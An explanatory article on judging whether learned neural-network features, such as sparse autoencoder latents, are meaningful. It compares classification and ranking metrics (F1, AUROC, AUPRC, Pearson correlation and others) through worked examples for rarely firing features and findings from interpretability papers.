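# How to judge whether a learned feature is meaningful: ranking metrics, classification metrics and their limits

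## What is being judged, and against what

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. A researcher picks one number, collects the inputs that make it high, and guesses what it responds to, such as Korean text. The guess may be wrong, or right only about the most striking cases, so researchers have developed many scores for checking it.

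The object being judged is a *feature*, a term that researchers use loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions, wrote with one in mind, and advised against committing to it too early. For scoring, it is enough to define a feature as any single number that a network computes from an input and that may represent a concept. It can be a neuron, which is one entry in a layer's list of activations, or a direction, which is a weighted sum of those entries. A feature *fires* on an input when its activation exceeds a threshold that the evaluator must choose.

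### From neurons to latents

Neurons would be the convenient features to study. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*. As a rough indication of the scale of the problem, the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, which is under 2%. GPT-4 may have explained some of the other neurons poorly, so they can't all be counted as polysemantic.

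The usual explanation is *superposition*, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial features, in the simplest case five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when they were rarely active, it stored extra ones along directions that were not perpendicular to each other. Such directions interfere, but two rare features seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. If large networks do the same, a concept will often correspond to a direction that involves many neurons, and a single neuron will seem to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

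The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. In a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues, a single on/off neuron receives four kinds of input that never occur together, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two concepts, even though there is no superposition.

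Either way, researchers want better units than neurons, and the most popular tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a separate model that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer vector

z = ReLU(Ex + b),

where E is a matrix of learned weights, b a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, one feature in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents,

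x̂ = Dz + d.

Each column of D is one latent's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁, which is λ times the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any input. The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents.

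This objective does not refer to concepts. After training, a latent is an unlabeled pattern of weights, and whether it represents anything is still an open question.

### Five things that "meaningful" can mean

People who call a feature meaningful may be making any of at least five claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and much of the confusion about scores comes from conflating them.

1. *Its firing matches a known concept.* Someone has labelled the test inputs in advance, for instance as French or not French, and a score compares the labels with the activations. Classification metrics such as precision, recall and F1 count hits and misses at a threshold. Ranking metrics such as AUROC and AUPRC measure how far the inputs with the concept come out above the inputs without it.
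2. *A short text predicts its firing.* Here nobody knows the concept beforehand. A language model reads inputs on which the feature fires and writes an *explanation*, a short text that describes what the feature responds to. A *judge*, also a language model, then uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires on other inputs, and the score measures how well it does.
3. *Its firing examples belong together.* This needs no label and no text. One kind of human study shows people a group of inputs on which the feature runs high and asks whether a new input resembles them. A feature for some graphical pattern that has no name could do well here and badly on any test that goes through words.
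4. *It helps in a task.* A researcher trains a small classifier on a few features, or switches features off and measures what changes. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, include one that starts from a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when it should predict profession. The score depends on how much its accuracy improves once they set a handful of latents to zero.
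5. *It was learned from the model and did not arise by chance.* No single score can show this. It takes a comparison with a *control*, such as the same procedure run on a network whose weights are random.

These categories overlap somewhat. A classifier built on one latent comes close to testing whether that latent matches a concept, and Karvonen and colleagues class it as "concept detection". With more latents, it tests what they can do jointly.

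An explanation can predict a latent well without being evidence that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with randomised weights. In many settings, explanations of the resulting latents scored about as well as explanations of latents from trained models. The latents from the random models tended to fire on one token (a word or piece of a word) or a few tokens, so an explanation that names those tokens predicts such a latent very well.

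### Two lists and a score

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) reduces the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies to one form, called NeuronEval. Running the network on test inputs x₁, …, xₙ gives a vector a of the feature's activations, one per input. A second vector c records how strongly each input contains a candidate concept. Its entries may be zeros and ones, the fraction of human raters who saw the concept, or a language model's estimates. The evaluation is a function s(a, c) that returns a single number.

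Procedures that look quite different all obtain values for a and c and compute a number from them. In one, human raters look at the inputs with the highest activations and mark whether each fits the explanation. In another, a researcher compares a vision neuron's activations with an image collection that annotators have labelled pixel by pixel. In a third, a language model reads an explanation and guesses each token's activation, and the score is the correlation between the guessed and real values.

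What remains is four choices:

- the metric, that is, the function s;
- the source of the labels in c, which may be an existing labelled dataset, human raters, a model's guesses, or the prompts from which a generator produced the inputs;
- the granularity, meaning whether one entry stands for a token, a pixel, a whole passage or a whole image;
- the test data, which should not overlap with the inputs from which someone wrote the explanation.

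Two papers can both report "an interpretability score" while differing on all four. Metrics that count hits and misses also require choosing a firing threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues count the top fraction α of activations as firing, for example the top 5%, and tune α separately for each metric on a small held-out set of neurons.

The form's inventors acknowledge that it covers what makes a feature fire but not how the feature then affects the network's output. A good description of what makes a feature fire may be a poor description of that effect.

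### Which side is the predictor?

Precision and recall are the most familiar ways to compare two lists of zeros and ones, but they cause a lot of trouble in this field. Precision is the share of the cases flagged by the predictor that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive cases that the predictor flags. Both definitions depend on which list is the prediction and which is the truth, and the form s(a, c) doesn't specify this.

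Oikarinen and colleagues usually treat the explanation as the predictor and the feature's firing as the truth. They call this the simulation framing, since the explanation is used to simulate the feature. One can also swap the roles, treating the feature as a detector for the concept and the concept labels as the truth. True positives and true negatives stay the same, but an input on which the feature fires without the concept changes from a miss to a false alarm. Precision under one framing is therefore recall under the other. For example, a vision study from 2015 reported as precision a quantity that Oikarinen and colleagues list as recall. AUROC and AUPRC also change when the roles swap. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, does not change, and neither does intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs where both lists have a one divided by the number where at least one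 does.

Their worked example uses six test images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The feature is a "pets" neuron that fires only on the first three, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). With the explanation as the predictor, four candidate explanations score as follows. The F1 column is not in the original example but is calculated from the same counts.

| Explanation | Images it covers | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
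|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Dog" is too narrow. Its precision is perfect because the neuron fires on every dog, but its recall is lower because it leaves out the cat. "Animal" is too broad, so its recall is perfect but its precision falls to one half. "Dog", "cat" and "pet" tie on precision, while "pet" and "animal" tie on recall. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on IoU and F1. If the neuron is treated as the predictor instead, the precision and recall values swap, and IoU and F1 stay the same. Oikarinen and colleagues based two sanity checks for metrics on this distinction between explanations that are too narrow and those that are too broad.

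The same pattern applies, at least approximately, to polysemantic features. If a neuron fires on cat faces or car fronts, "cat faces" is too narrow an explanation, with high precision but poor recall. The popular procedure of showing raters only the highest activations is weak because it measures only recall, so an overly broad explanation such as "animal" would pass.

The scores in this example depend on the test images. If three chairs replaced the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, every animal in the test would be a pet. "Animal" would then cover exactly the images on which the neuron fires and would score 1.00 in every column, the same as "pet", even though the neuron and the metrics had not changed.

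### Why reconstruction error and sparsity do not settle it

SAE training already measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations and how few latents it uses to do so, but these measurements aren't enough to judge whether it is working. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for one easily measured quantity that would show this for their autoencoder, and found nothing satisfactory.

Both numbers measure the dictionary as a whole, so they are little help in judging any particular latent. An SAE can also score well on them without being useful. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, note that an autoencoder that merely copied its input would reconstruct it perfectly and explain nothing. Requiring sparsity rules out copying, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary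 with one active latent per input could in theory still reconstruct everything, and it would amount to a list of the inputs.

Training an SAE for sparsity can make a latent harder to name. Suppose one latent fires on mammals and another on pigs, so every pig activates both. Training can reduce this to one by changing the mammal latent to fire on all mammals except pigs. This improves the sparsity figure, but "mammals except pigs" is harder to identify as a concept than "mammals". Researchers call this effect *feature absorption*.

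SAEs with about equal reconstruction and sparsity can differ widely in how many true directions they recover. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a matching sparsity target. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for perfect reconstruction. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, all four SAEs reached about 0.71, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Building data this way assumes superposition, so the percentages may not carry over to real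 models.

The two numbers still have some value. Marks and colleagues observe that better reconstruction has tended to go with better interpretability results in past work, and Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient". An SAE that reconstructs the activations badly has missed something. But in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, even the good reconstructions missed the rare directions, because all four SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequently active ones.

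## Computing the metrics for a feature that rarely fires

Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on almost every input, which makes them awkward to score. If a feature fires on one passage in a thousand, some standard metrics mostly measure how well an explanation does on the 999 passages where the feature is inactive.

This section uses the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". It comes from a 2024 post by EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, which gave "the word stop" as an explanation that is too broad and "stop after don't" as one that is too narrow. The counts below are hypothetical. The feature fires in 100 of 100,000 test passages, so the *base rate*, or share of positive cases, is 0.001. The metrics measure how well an explanation predicts which passages the feature actually fires in.

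- The good explanation flags 100 passages, and the feature fires in 90 of them.
- The broad explanation, "the word stop", flags 1,000 passages, including all 100 in which the feature fires.
- The narrow explanation, "stop after don't", flags 50 passages, and the feature fires in every one.

Each explanation splits the passages into true positives (TP, flagged and firing), false positives (FP, flagged but not firing), false negatives (FN, firing but not flagged) and true negatives (TN, neither flagged nor firing). The good explanation gives 90 TP, 10 FP, 10 FN and 99,890 TN. The broad one gives 100, 900, 0 and 99,000 in the same order, and the narrow one gives 50, 0, 50 and 99,900.

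### Metrics that count hits and misses

*Accuracy* is the share of all n passages on which the explanation is right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / n.

The good explanation has an accuracy of 0.9998 and the broad one 0.991. These two are in the right order, but an explanation that flags nothing scores 0.999, higher than the broad one, because it is right about the 99,900 passages in which the feature doesn't fire. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of how SAE features differ between training runs, still uses accuracy. It scores an explanation by the share of passages on which the judge's yes-or-no prediction matches the feature, and keeps only features above 0.7 for part of its analysis. How strict such a cutoff is depends on the mix of passages in the test. On the 100,000 passages here, an explanation that flags nothing would easily pass.

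*Balanced accuracy* is meant to fix this. It averages the accuracy on firing passages and the accuracy on non-firing ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

Under balanced accuracy, flagging nothing scores 0.5. The good explanation scores 0.950 and the broad one 0.995, so the worse explanation ranks higher. The broad explanation's 900 false alarms outnumber the real firings nine to one, but they are only 0.9% of the non-firing passages and lower its score by less than 0.005. The good explanation's 10 misses are 10% of the firing passages and lower its score by 0.05. EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy to account for the unequal numbers in its tests, which had 50 firing and 20 non-firing examples per feature. That adjustment doesn't correct for the much larger imbalance in ordinary text.

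*Precision* and *recall* look only at flagged passages and firing passages respectively:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN).

The good explanation gets 0.90 on both. The broad one has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, and the narrow one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.50. *F1* and *intersection over union* (IoU) each combine the two kinds of error into one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

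F1 is 0.90 for the good explanation, 0.67 for the narrow one and 0.18 for the broad one. IoU gives different scores but always ranks explanations in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), which rises whenever IoU rises.

The last four formulas don't contain TN, so adding a million passages that don't contain "stop" would leave precision, recall, F1 and IoU unchanged, while accuracy and balanced accuracy would rise towards their maximum for any explanation with perfect recall.

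### Metrics that use graded values

Counting requires a yes or no for both the predictor and the target. Often at least one of them is a matter of degree, because activations vary in strength and a judge can report how confident it is. Ranking metrics use the predictor's graded values without reducing them to yes or no.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random firing passage gets a higher score from the predictor than a random non-firing one, with ties counting half. If there are P firing passages i and N non-firing passages j, and cᵢ is the predictor's score for passage i, then

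AUROC = (1 / PN) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[cᵢ > cⱼ] + ½ · 1[cᵢ = cⱼ] ),

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise.

When the predictor outputs only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. Write r for recall and f for the *false-positive rate*, FP / (FP + TN). A firing passage scores higher than a non-firing one when the explanation flags only the firing passage, which has probability r(1 − f). The two tie when the explanation flags both or neither, which has probability rf + (1 − r)(1 − f). Adding half the probability of a tie to the first probability gives ½(r + 1 − f), the average of recall and accuracy on non-firing passages. So the AUROC is also 0.995 for the broad explanation and 0.950 for the good one.

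*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, comes from lowering a threshold through the predictor's distinct scores and recording recall Rₖ and precision Pₖ at each step k:

AUPRC = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ.

Researchers call this sum *average precision*. For a yes-or-no predictor it has two terms, r × precision + (1 − r) × base rate, because the last step flags everything. The good explanation gets 0.81 and the broad one 0.10.

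A judge that can give partial scores can do better than either explanation alone. Suppose it gives 2 points to the 100 passages that the good explanation flags, 1 point to the other 900 that contain "stop", and 0 to the rest. The 10 firings that the good explanation missed now rank above the 99,000 passages without "stop". AUROC rises from 0.950 to 0.9995, while AUPRC rises only from 0.81 to 0.82. The good explanation's low AUROC therefore came almost entirely from the judge having to answer no about those 10 passages, so an evaluator who reports AUROC should say whether the judge could give partial scores.

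*Pearson correlation* uses the grades on both sides. With aᵢ as the feature's activation on passage i, bars for averages and σ for standard deviations,

correlation = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σₐ σ_c).

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line. If both lists are yes-or-no and mostly no, it is very close to the square root of precision × recall, which is 0.90 for the good explanation and 0.31 for the broad one.

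*Spearman correlation* is Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values, which helps when the relation is monotonic but not linear. It works poorly for a rare feature whose inactive values are small but not exactly zero, because the ranks of those thousands of tiny values count as much as the ranks of the firings.

*Mean activation difference* (MAD) is the average activation on flagged passages minus the average activation on the rest. If the feature's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, MAD is 0.90 for the good explanation but nearly 1 for the narrow one, because the feature fires on every passage the narrow explanation flags, and the 50 firings that explanation misses barely raise the average over the other 99,950 passages. MAD is also in units of activation, so you can't compare its values for two features on different scales without rescaling them first.

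| Metric | Good | Broad | Narrow | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9998 | 0.9910 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | 0.950 | 0.995 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AUPRC | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.71 | undefined |
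| MAD (activation 0 or 1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | undefined |

### How the base rate changes precision

Running a judge on 100,000 passages for each of thousands of features is expensive, so evaluators usually build a small test in which firing passages are far more common than in ordinary text. This changes precision drastically, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let π be the base rate. Of all passages, a share πr are both firing and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f are flagged without firing. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

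precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Recall and the false-positive rate are each computed on only one kind of passage, so they stay the same when the mix changes. For the broad explanation, r = 1 and f = 900 / 99,900, or about 0.009. With π = 0.001, the formula gives the same precision as before, 0.10. With π = 0.5, as in a half-and-half test, it gives 0.99.

On a half-and-half test, the broad explanation's F1 rises from 0.18 to 0.996 and the good one's from 0.90 to 0.947, so the broad explanation now ranks higher. The order also flips for Pearson correlation (0.991 against 0.904) and AUPRC (0.991 against 0.950). Choosing F1 over accuracy doesn't prevent this if balancing the test set has already removed the imbalance that F1 was supposed to handle.

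Published evaluations use this design. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) studied SAE-like models whose latents can only be on or off. For each feature, a language model classified 50 firing passages and 50 random non-firing ones. They reported F1 because they considered accuracy misleading when features are mostly inactive, but their test sets were balanced. One feature had perfect scores with an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants, yet they found passages where the word appeared and the feature did not fire on it. They attributed the inflated score partly to choosing the non-firing passages at random.

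In the "stop" example, fifty random non-firing passages contain an average of 0.45 false alarms from the broad explanation. In about 64% of such tests they contain none, and the explanation gets a perfect score.

Quirke and colleagues also report a *frequency-adjusted F1*, an average over features that weights each one by how often it fires. Some of their on/off latents fired on more than half of all tokens and were hard to interpret, but a plain average counts each of these the same as a latent that fires once in a million tokens. With the weighting, the average F1 for picking out firing passages fell from 0.839 to 0.702 for on/off latents from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, but stayed at 0.670 for ordinary latents. In the smaller SmolLM2-135M, weighting often put the ordinary latents ahead. But each feature's F1 still comes from a test in which half the passages make the feature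 fire, so the adjustment doesn't lower the score of a broad explanation for a rare feature.

For that, an evaluator needs to compute F1 at a chosen base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models with SAEs, gives a *calibrated F1* that does this. In the notation used here, with π₀ as the chosen base rate,

F1 at π₀ = 2r / [2r + f(1 − π₀)/π₀ + (1 − r)].

With π₀ = 0.001, the broad explanation gets 0.18 again, whatever the proportion of firing and non-firing passages in the test. The formula also lets an evaluator score every feature at one common base rate, but it can't make up for too few negatives. If a sample of 50 contains no false alarms, the estimate of f is zero and the calibrated F1 is as inflated as the ordinary one. A thousand random non-firing passages would contain about nine of the broad explanation's false alarms, which is enough to notice. Deliberately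 chosen hard negatives can reveal the problem with fewer passages.

### Damaging a correct explanation on purpose

The "stop" example makes some metrics look bad, but it is a single invented case. Oikarinen and colleagues systematically tested 18 metrics for the same weaknesses. They took neurons with a known or well-matched concept, damaged the concept's labels in a controlled way, and checked whether each metric's score fell.

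The *missing-labels test* changes each positive label to zero with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The *extra-labels test* changes random negatives to positives until the number of positives has roughly doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too general. If the original labels matched the neuron perfectly, the labels from the first test have precision 1 and recall 0.5, like the narrow explanation of "stop", and those from the second have precision 0.5 and recall 1.

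A metric succeeds on a neuron if its score, rescaled from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.001. It passes if it succeeds on more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on neurons and classifier outputs in eight settings, covering object, scene and bird images as well as web text. They also ran them on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly and fire at rates from about 0.5 down to 0.0001.

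The simulated neurons explain most of the failures. For a perfect match, doubling the number of positive labels lowers F1 from 1 to 2/3 at any firing rate, but it lowers balanced accuracy by only γ / (2(1 − γ)), where γ is the firing rate. That drop is obvious at γ = 0.1, where it is 0.056, but too small to count at γ = 0.001, where it is 0.0005. AUROC also passes the extra-labels test at the three higher firing rates and fails at 0.001 and 0.0001, so its average over the five rates is 60%.

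AUROC does fall when the labels get worse, and the cutoff of 0.001 is arbitrary. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried other cutoffs on the output neurons of an image classifier, AUROC passed for 85% of neurons at 0.0001, 29% at 0.001 and 12% at 0.01. The cutoff therefore matters a lot for AUROC in that setting, but hardly at all for F1. They argue that AUROC fails at any fixed cutoff if a neuron fires rarely enough, whereas F1 on a perfectly matched neuron passes at any cutoff below one third. The small differences in AUROC also matter in practice. In the "stop" example, it ranks a perfect explanation only slightly above a broad one, so a few misses by an otherwise good explanation are enough to reverse the order.

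Because random extra labels may not resemble real overgeneralisation, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real categories, replacing an image class with the next broader class in a hierarchy of word meanings. F1, AUPRC and Pearson correlation still passed for more than 99% of neurons. AUROC passed for 52%, up from 17% with random labels, but this was still too low to pass the test overall.

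Oikarinen and colleagues' second test uses the output neurons of a classifier, whose functions are known because training ties each neuron to one class or one next token. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate explanation and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They summarised each ranking with a separate AUPRC, where 1 means that every correct pair outscored every incorrect one and chance is near 0. The table gives the results on real neurons for both kinds of test, averaged over settings.

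| Metric | Missing labels: neurons credited | Extra labels: neurons credited | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
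| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |

The metrics that pass are F1, IoU, AUPRC, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages. Recall fails because extra labels can never lower it, and precision fails because randomly removing labels leaves it unchanged on average. Pearson correlation performs best in the second test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that metrics that keep the graded activations have an advantage because converting activations to yes or no discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

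The averages hide some variation. On the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 passed the missing-labels test for only 57% of neurons, while Pearson correlation passed for 99%. For hidden neurons, whose function nobody knows, Oikarinen and colleagues treated the concept with the highest IoU as the "correct" one. That choice probably gives IoU and F1 some advantage in those two settings, but the simulated neurons don't have this problem, and their results agree with the overall result.

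The difficulty of the second test depends on the candidate labels. With 1,000 non-overlapping image classes, most metrics scored nearly perfectly, including recall (0.999), AUROC (0.997) and Pearson correlation (almost exactly 1). The evaluators then added 400 neurons and labels for broader categories, so the candidates for a single-class neuron now included the label for its whole category. Recall fell to 0.083 and AUROC to 0.714, while AUPRC still scored 0.884 and Pearson correlation 0.940. A metric that can identify the right concept among unrelated ones may therefore fail to distinguish it from a broader category, such as "dog" from "animal".

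A metric must pass the tests to be reliable, but passing is not enough, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both label tests and came second on known neurons, but adding a constant to every activation ruins its ranking, even though the next layer of the network could absorb the constant. Known neurons are also mostly output neurons, and hidden features may behave differently.

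### Why sampling from the top makes correlation fail

Computing a metric such as correlation properly requires labels for many passages on which the feature doesn't fire. Recall needs far fewer labels, because it uses only the passages on which the feature fires, and this is one reason it became popular in studies with human raters. *Top-and-random sampling* is a compromise that Bricken and colleagues, among others, have used with correlation. It takes half of the test cases from the feature's highest activations and the other half at random from the whole dataset.

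Pearson correlation fails the extra-labels test under this scheme. Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. The share of credited neurons fell from 99.9% to 60.3%, and the score on known neurons from 0.877 to 0.661. On simulated neurons with a firing rate of 0.001, doubling the labels lowers the ordinary correlation by 0.147 but the top-and-random version by only 0.0002.

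For example, in a sample of 25 passages where the "stop" feature fires and 25 random ones, the broad explanation flags all 25 firings. Each random passage has a 0.9% chance of being one of its false alarms, so about 80% of such samples contain no false alarms and give a correlation of exactly 1. The good explanation misses two or three of the 25 firings and typically gets about 0.90. On all 100,000 passages, the broad explanation got 0.31 and the good one 0.90. The sample includes many firings that an explanation can miss but too few random passages to reveal most false alarms, so the correlation measures something close to recall.

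EleutherAI similarly complained that in simulation scoring, where a judge guesses each token's activation, the judge could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. The arithmetic above suggests that the sampling contributes more to this problem than the correlation does. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same bias to explain an earlier finding that explanations with very high correlations on top-and-random samples had rather low F1 scores. An evaluator who knows how much more likely some passages were to be sampled than others can correct the bias by weighting the passages to restore their original proportions, although the random half must still be large enough to contain some false alarms.

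### The case for AUROC

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that AUPRC is the better metric whenever positives are rare. The criticism of AUROC so far rests on that belief. They found 424 papers that repeat the claim, of which 167 cite nothing for it and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

Their argument starts from how each metric treats false positives. Assume a predictor without ties, and set the threshold in turn at the score of each positive case. At each threshold t there is a false-positive rate FPR(t) and a share of all cases above the threshold, F(t). Then

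AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / F(t).

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is that AUPRC divides by F(t), the share of cases flagged. Few cases lie above a high threshold, so F(t) is tiny there and the division magnifies the false positives. For the broad explanation of "stop", the false-positive rate is 0.009 and the flagged share is 0.01, so a negligible rate becomes a loss of 0.9.

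The simplest ranking mistake is a negative placed immediately above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUROC by 1/PN wherever they are in the ranking, but the gain in AUPRC depends on their position. With 100 positives, moving the first from second place to first raises AUPRC by 0.005. Moving the last from place 1,001 to 1,000 raises it by about 0.000001, some 5,000 times less. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUROC when the use is unknown or misses are a serious problem. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and only the top of the list will be used, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

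They also show that AUPRC can favour improvements in a group with more positives. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, they repeatedly adjusted a ranking to raise its AUPRC. The ranking improved within the group with more positives, and under one procedure it got worse within the other group. Results on real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar rates of positives. The same problem could arise for a feature that fires more often in computer code than in prose, since the AUPRC of its explanation might mostly reflect performance on code.

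The strongest argument for using AUROC in interpretability is that its chance level is the same for every feature. A predictor that scores passages at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rate, while its AUPRC equals the feature's base rate. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore hundreds of times better than chance for the "stop" feature but no better than chance for a latent that fires on half of all passages. Since firing rates in one dictionary vary by many orders of magnitude, an average AUPRC over its latents depends on how often they fire as well as on how good the explanations are. F1, IoU and Pearson correlation also change with the base rate.

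AUROC is unaffected by the number of negatives only if the kind of negatives stays the same. Adding 900,000 passages without the word "stop" to the example raises the broad explanation's AUROC from 0.995 to 0.9995, because its false alarms become a smaller share of the negatives, but its precision remains 0.10. Two tests with the same base rate can give very different AUROCs if one contains more obviously irrelevant text.

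Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, compared AUROC with Pearson correlation for matching SAE features from a film recommender to genres, with the feature as the predictor and the genre as the truth. They thought correlation was the better measure of match quality, since AUROC can favour features with low precision. The best feature for mystery films had a higher AUROC than the best one for comedies (0.756 against 0.744) but a lower correlation (0.350 against 0.437). However, comedies made up 33% of the data and mysteries 10%, and correlation tends to be lower for rarer labels even when recall and the false-positive rate are the same. Some of the difference in correlation may therefore come from the base rate. They offer their preference as an observation and did not test it against an independent standard.

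The advice of McDermott and colleagues is compatible with that of Oikarinen and colleagues, because the two groups have different uses in mind. An explanation of a rare feature should identify where the feature fires. If nine in ten of its positive predictions are wrong, it fails, even if it rejects 99% of irrelevant passages. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend AUPRC in a similar case. AUPRC, F1 or Pearson correlation on a representative sample is therefore safer for choosing between explanations of one rare feature. To compare features that fire at very different rates, an evaluator can use AUROC, provided the negatives are of the same kind, or calibrate precision and F1 to a common base rate. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate as well takes no extra work, and for yes-or-no predictions it lets a reader work out precision and F1 at any other base rate.

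| Metric | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Simple; adequate on a balanced test | Close to 1 for an explanation that flags nothing, if the feature is rare |
| Balanced accuracy | Unaffected by the base rate; flagging nothing scores 0.5 | Barely falls when a broad explanation adds many false alarms |
| Precision | Exposes broad explanations | Ignores missed firings; inflated on half-and-half tests |
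| Recall | Exposes narrow explanations; cheap to label | Perfect for an explanation that flags everything |
| F1, IoU | Penalise both kinds of error; pass both label tests | Need a firing threshold; change with the base rate |
| AUROC | Uses graded predictions; chance is always 0.5 | Close to 1 for broad explanations of rare features; rises with easy negatives |
| AUPRC | Sensitive to false alarms near the top; passes both label tests | Chance level equals the base rate; little weight on low-ranked firings |
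| Pearson correlation | Uses graded activations; best on neurons of known function | Changes with the base rate; close to recall under top-and-random sampling |
| Spearman correlation | Allows for curved relations | Dominated by the order of inactive inputs |
| MAD | Tolerates incomplete concept labels | Rewards narrow explanations; depends on the scale of the activations |

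## Matching single features to labelled concepts

If the test inputs already have concept labels, a researcher can search for the feature that matches each concept without writing explanations. The feature is the predictor and the label is the truth, so precision falls when the feature fires on an input that lacks the concept.

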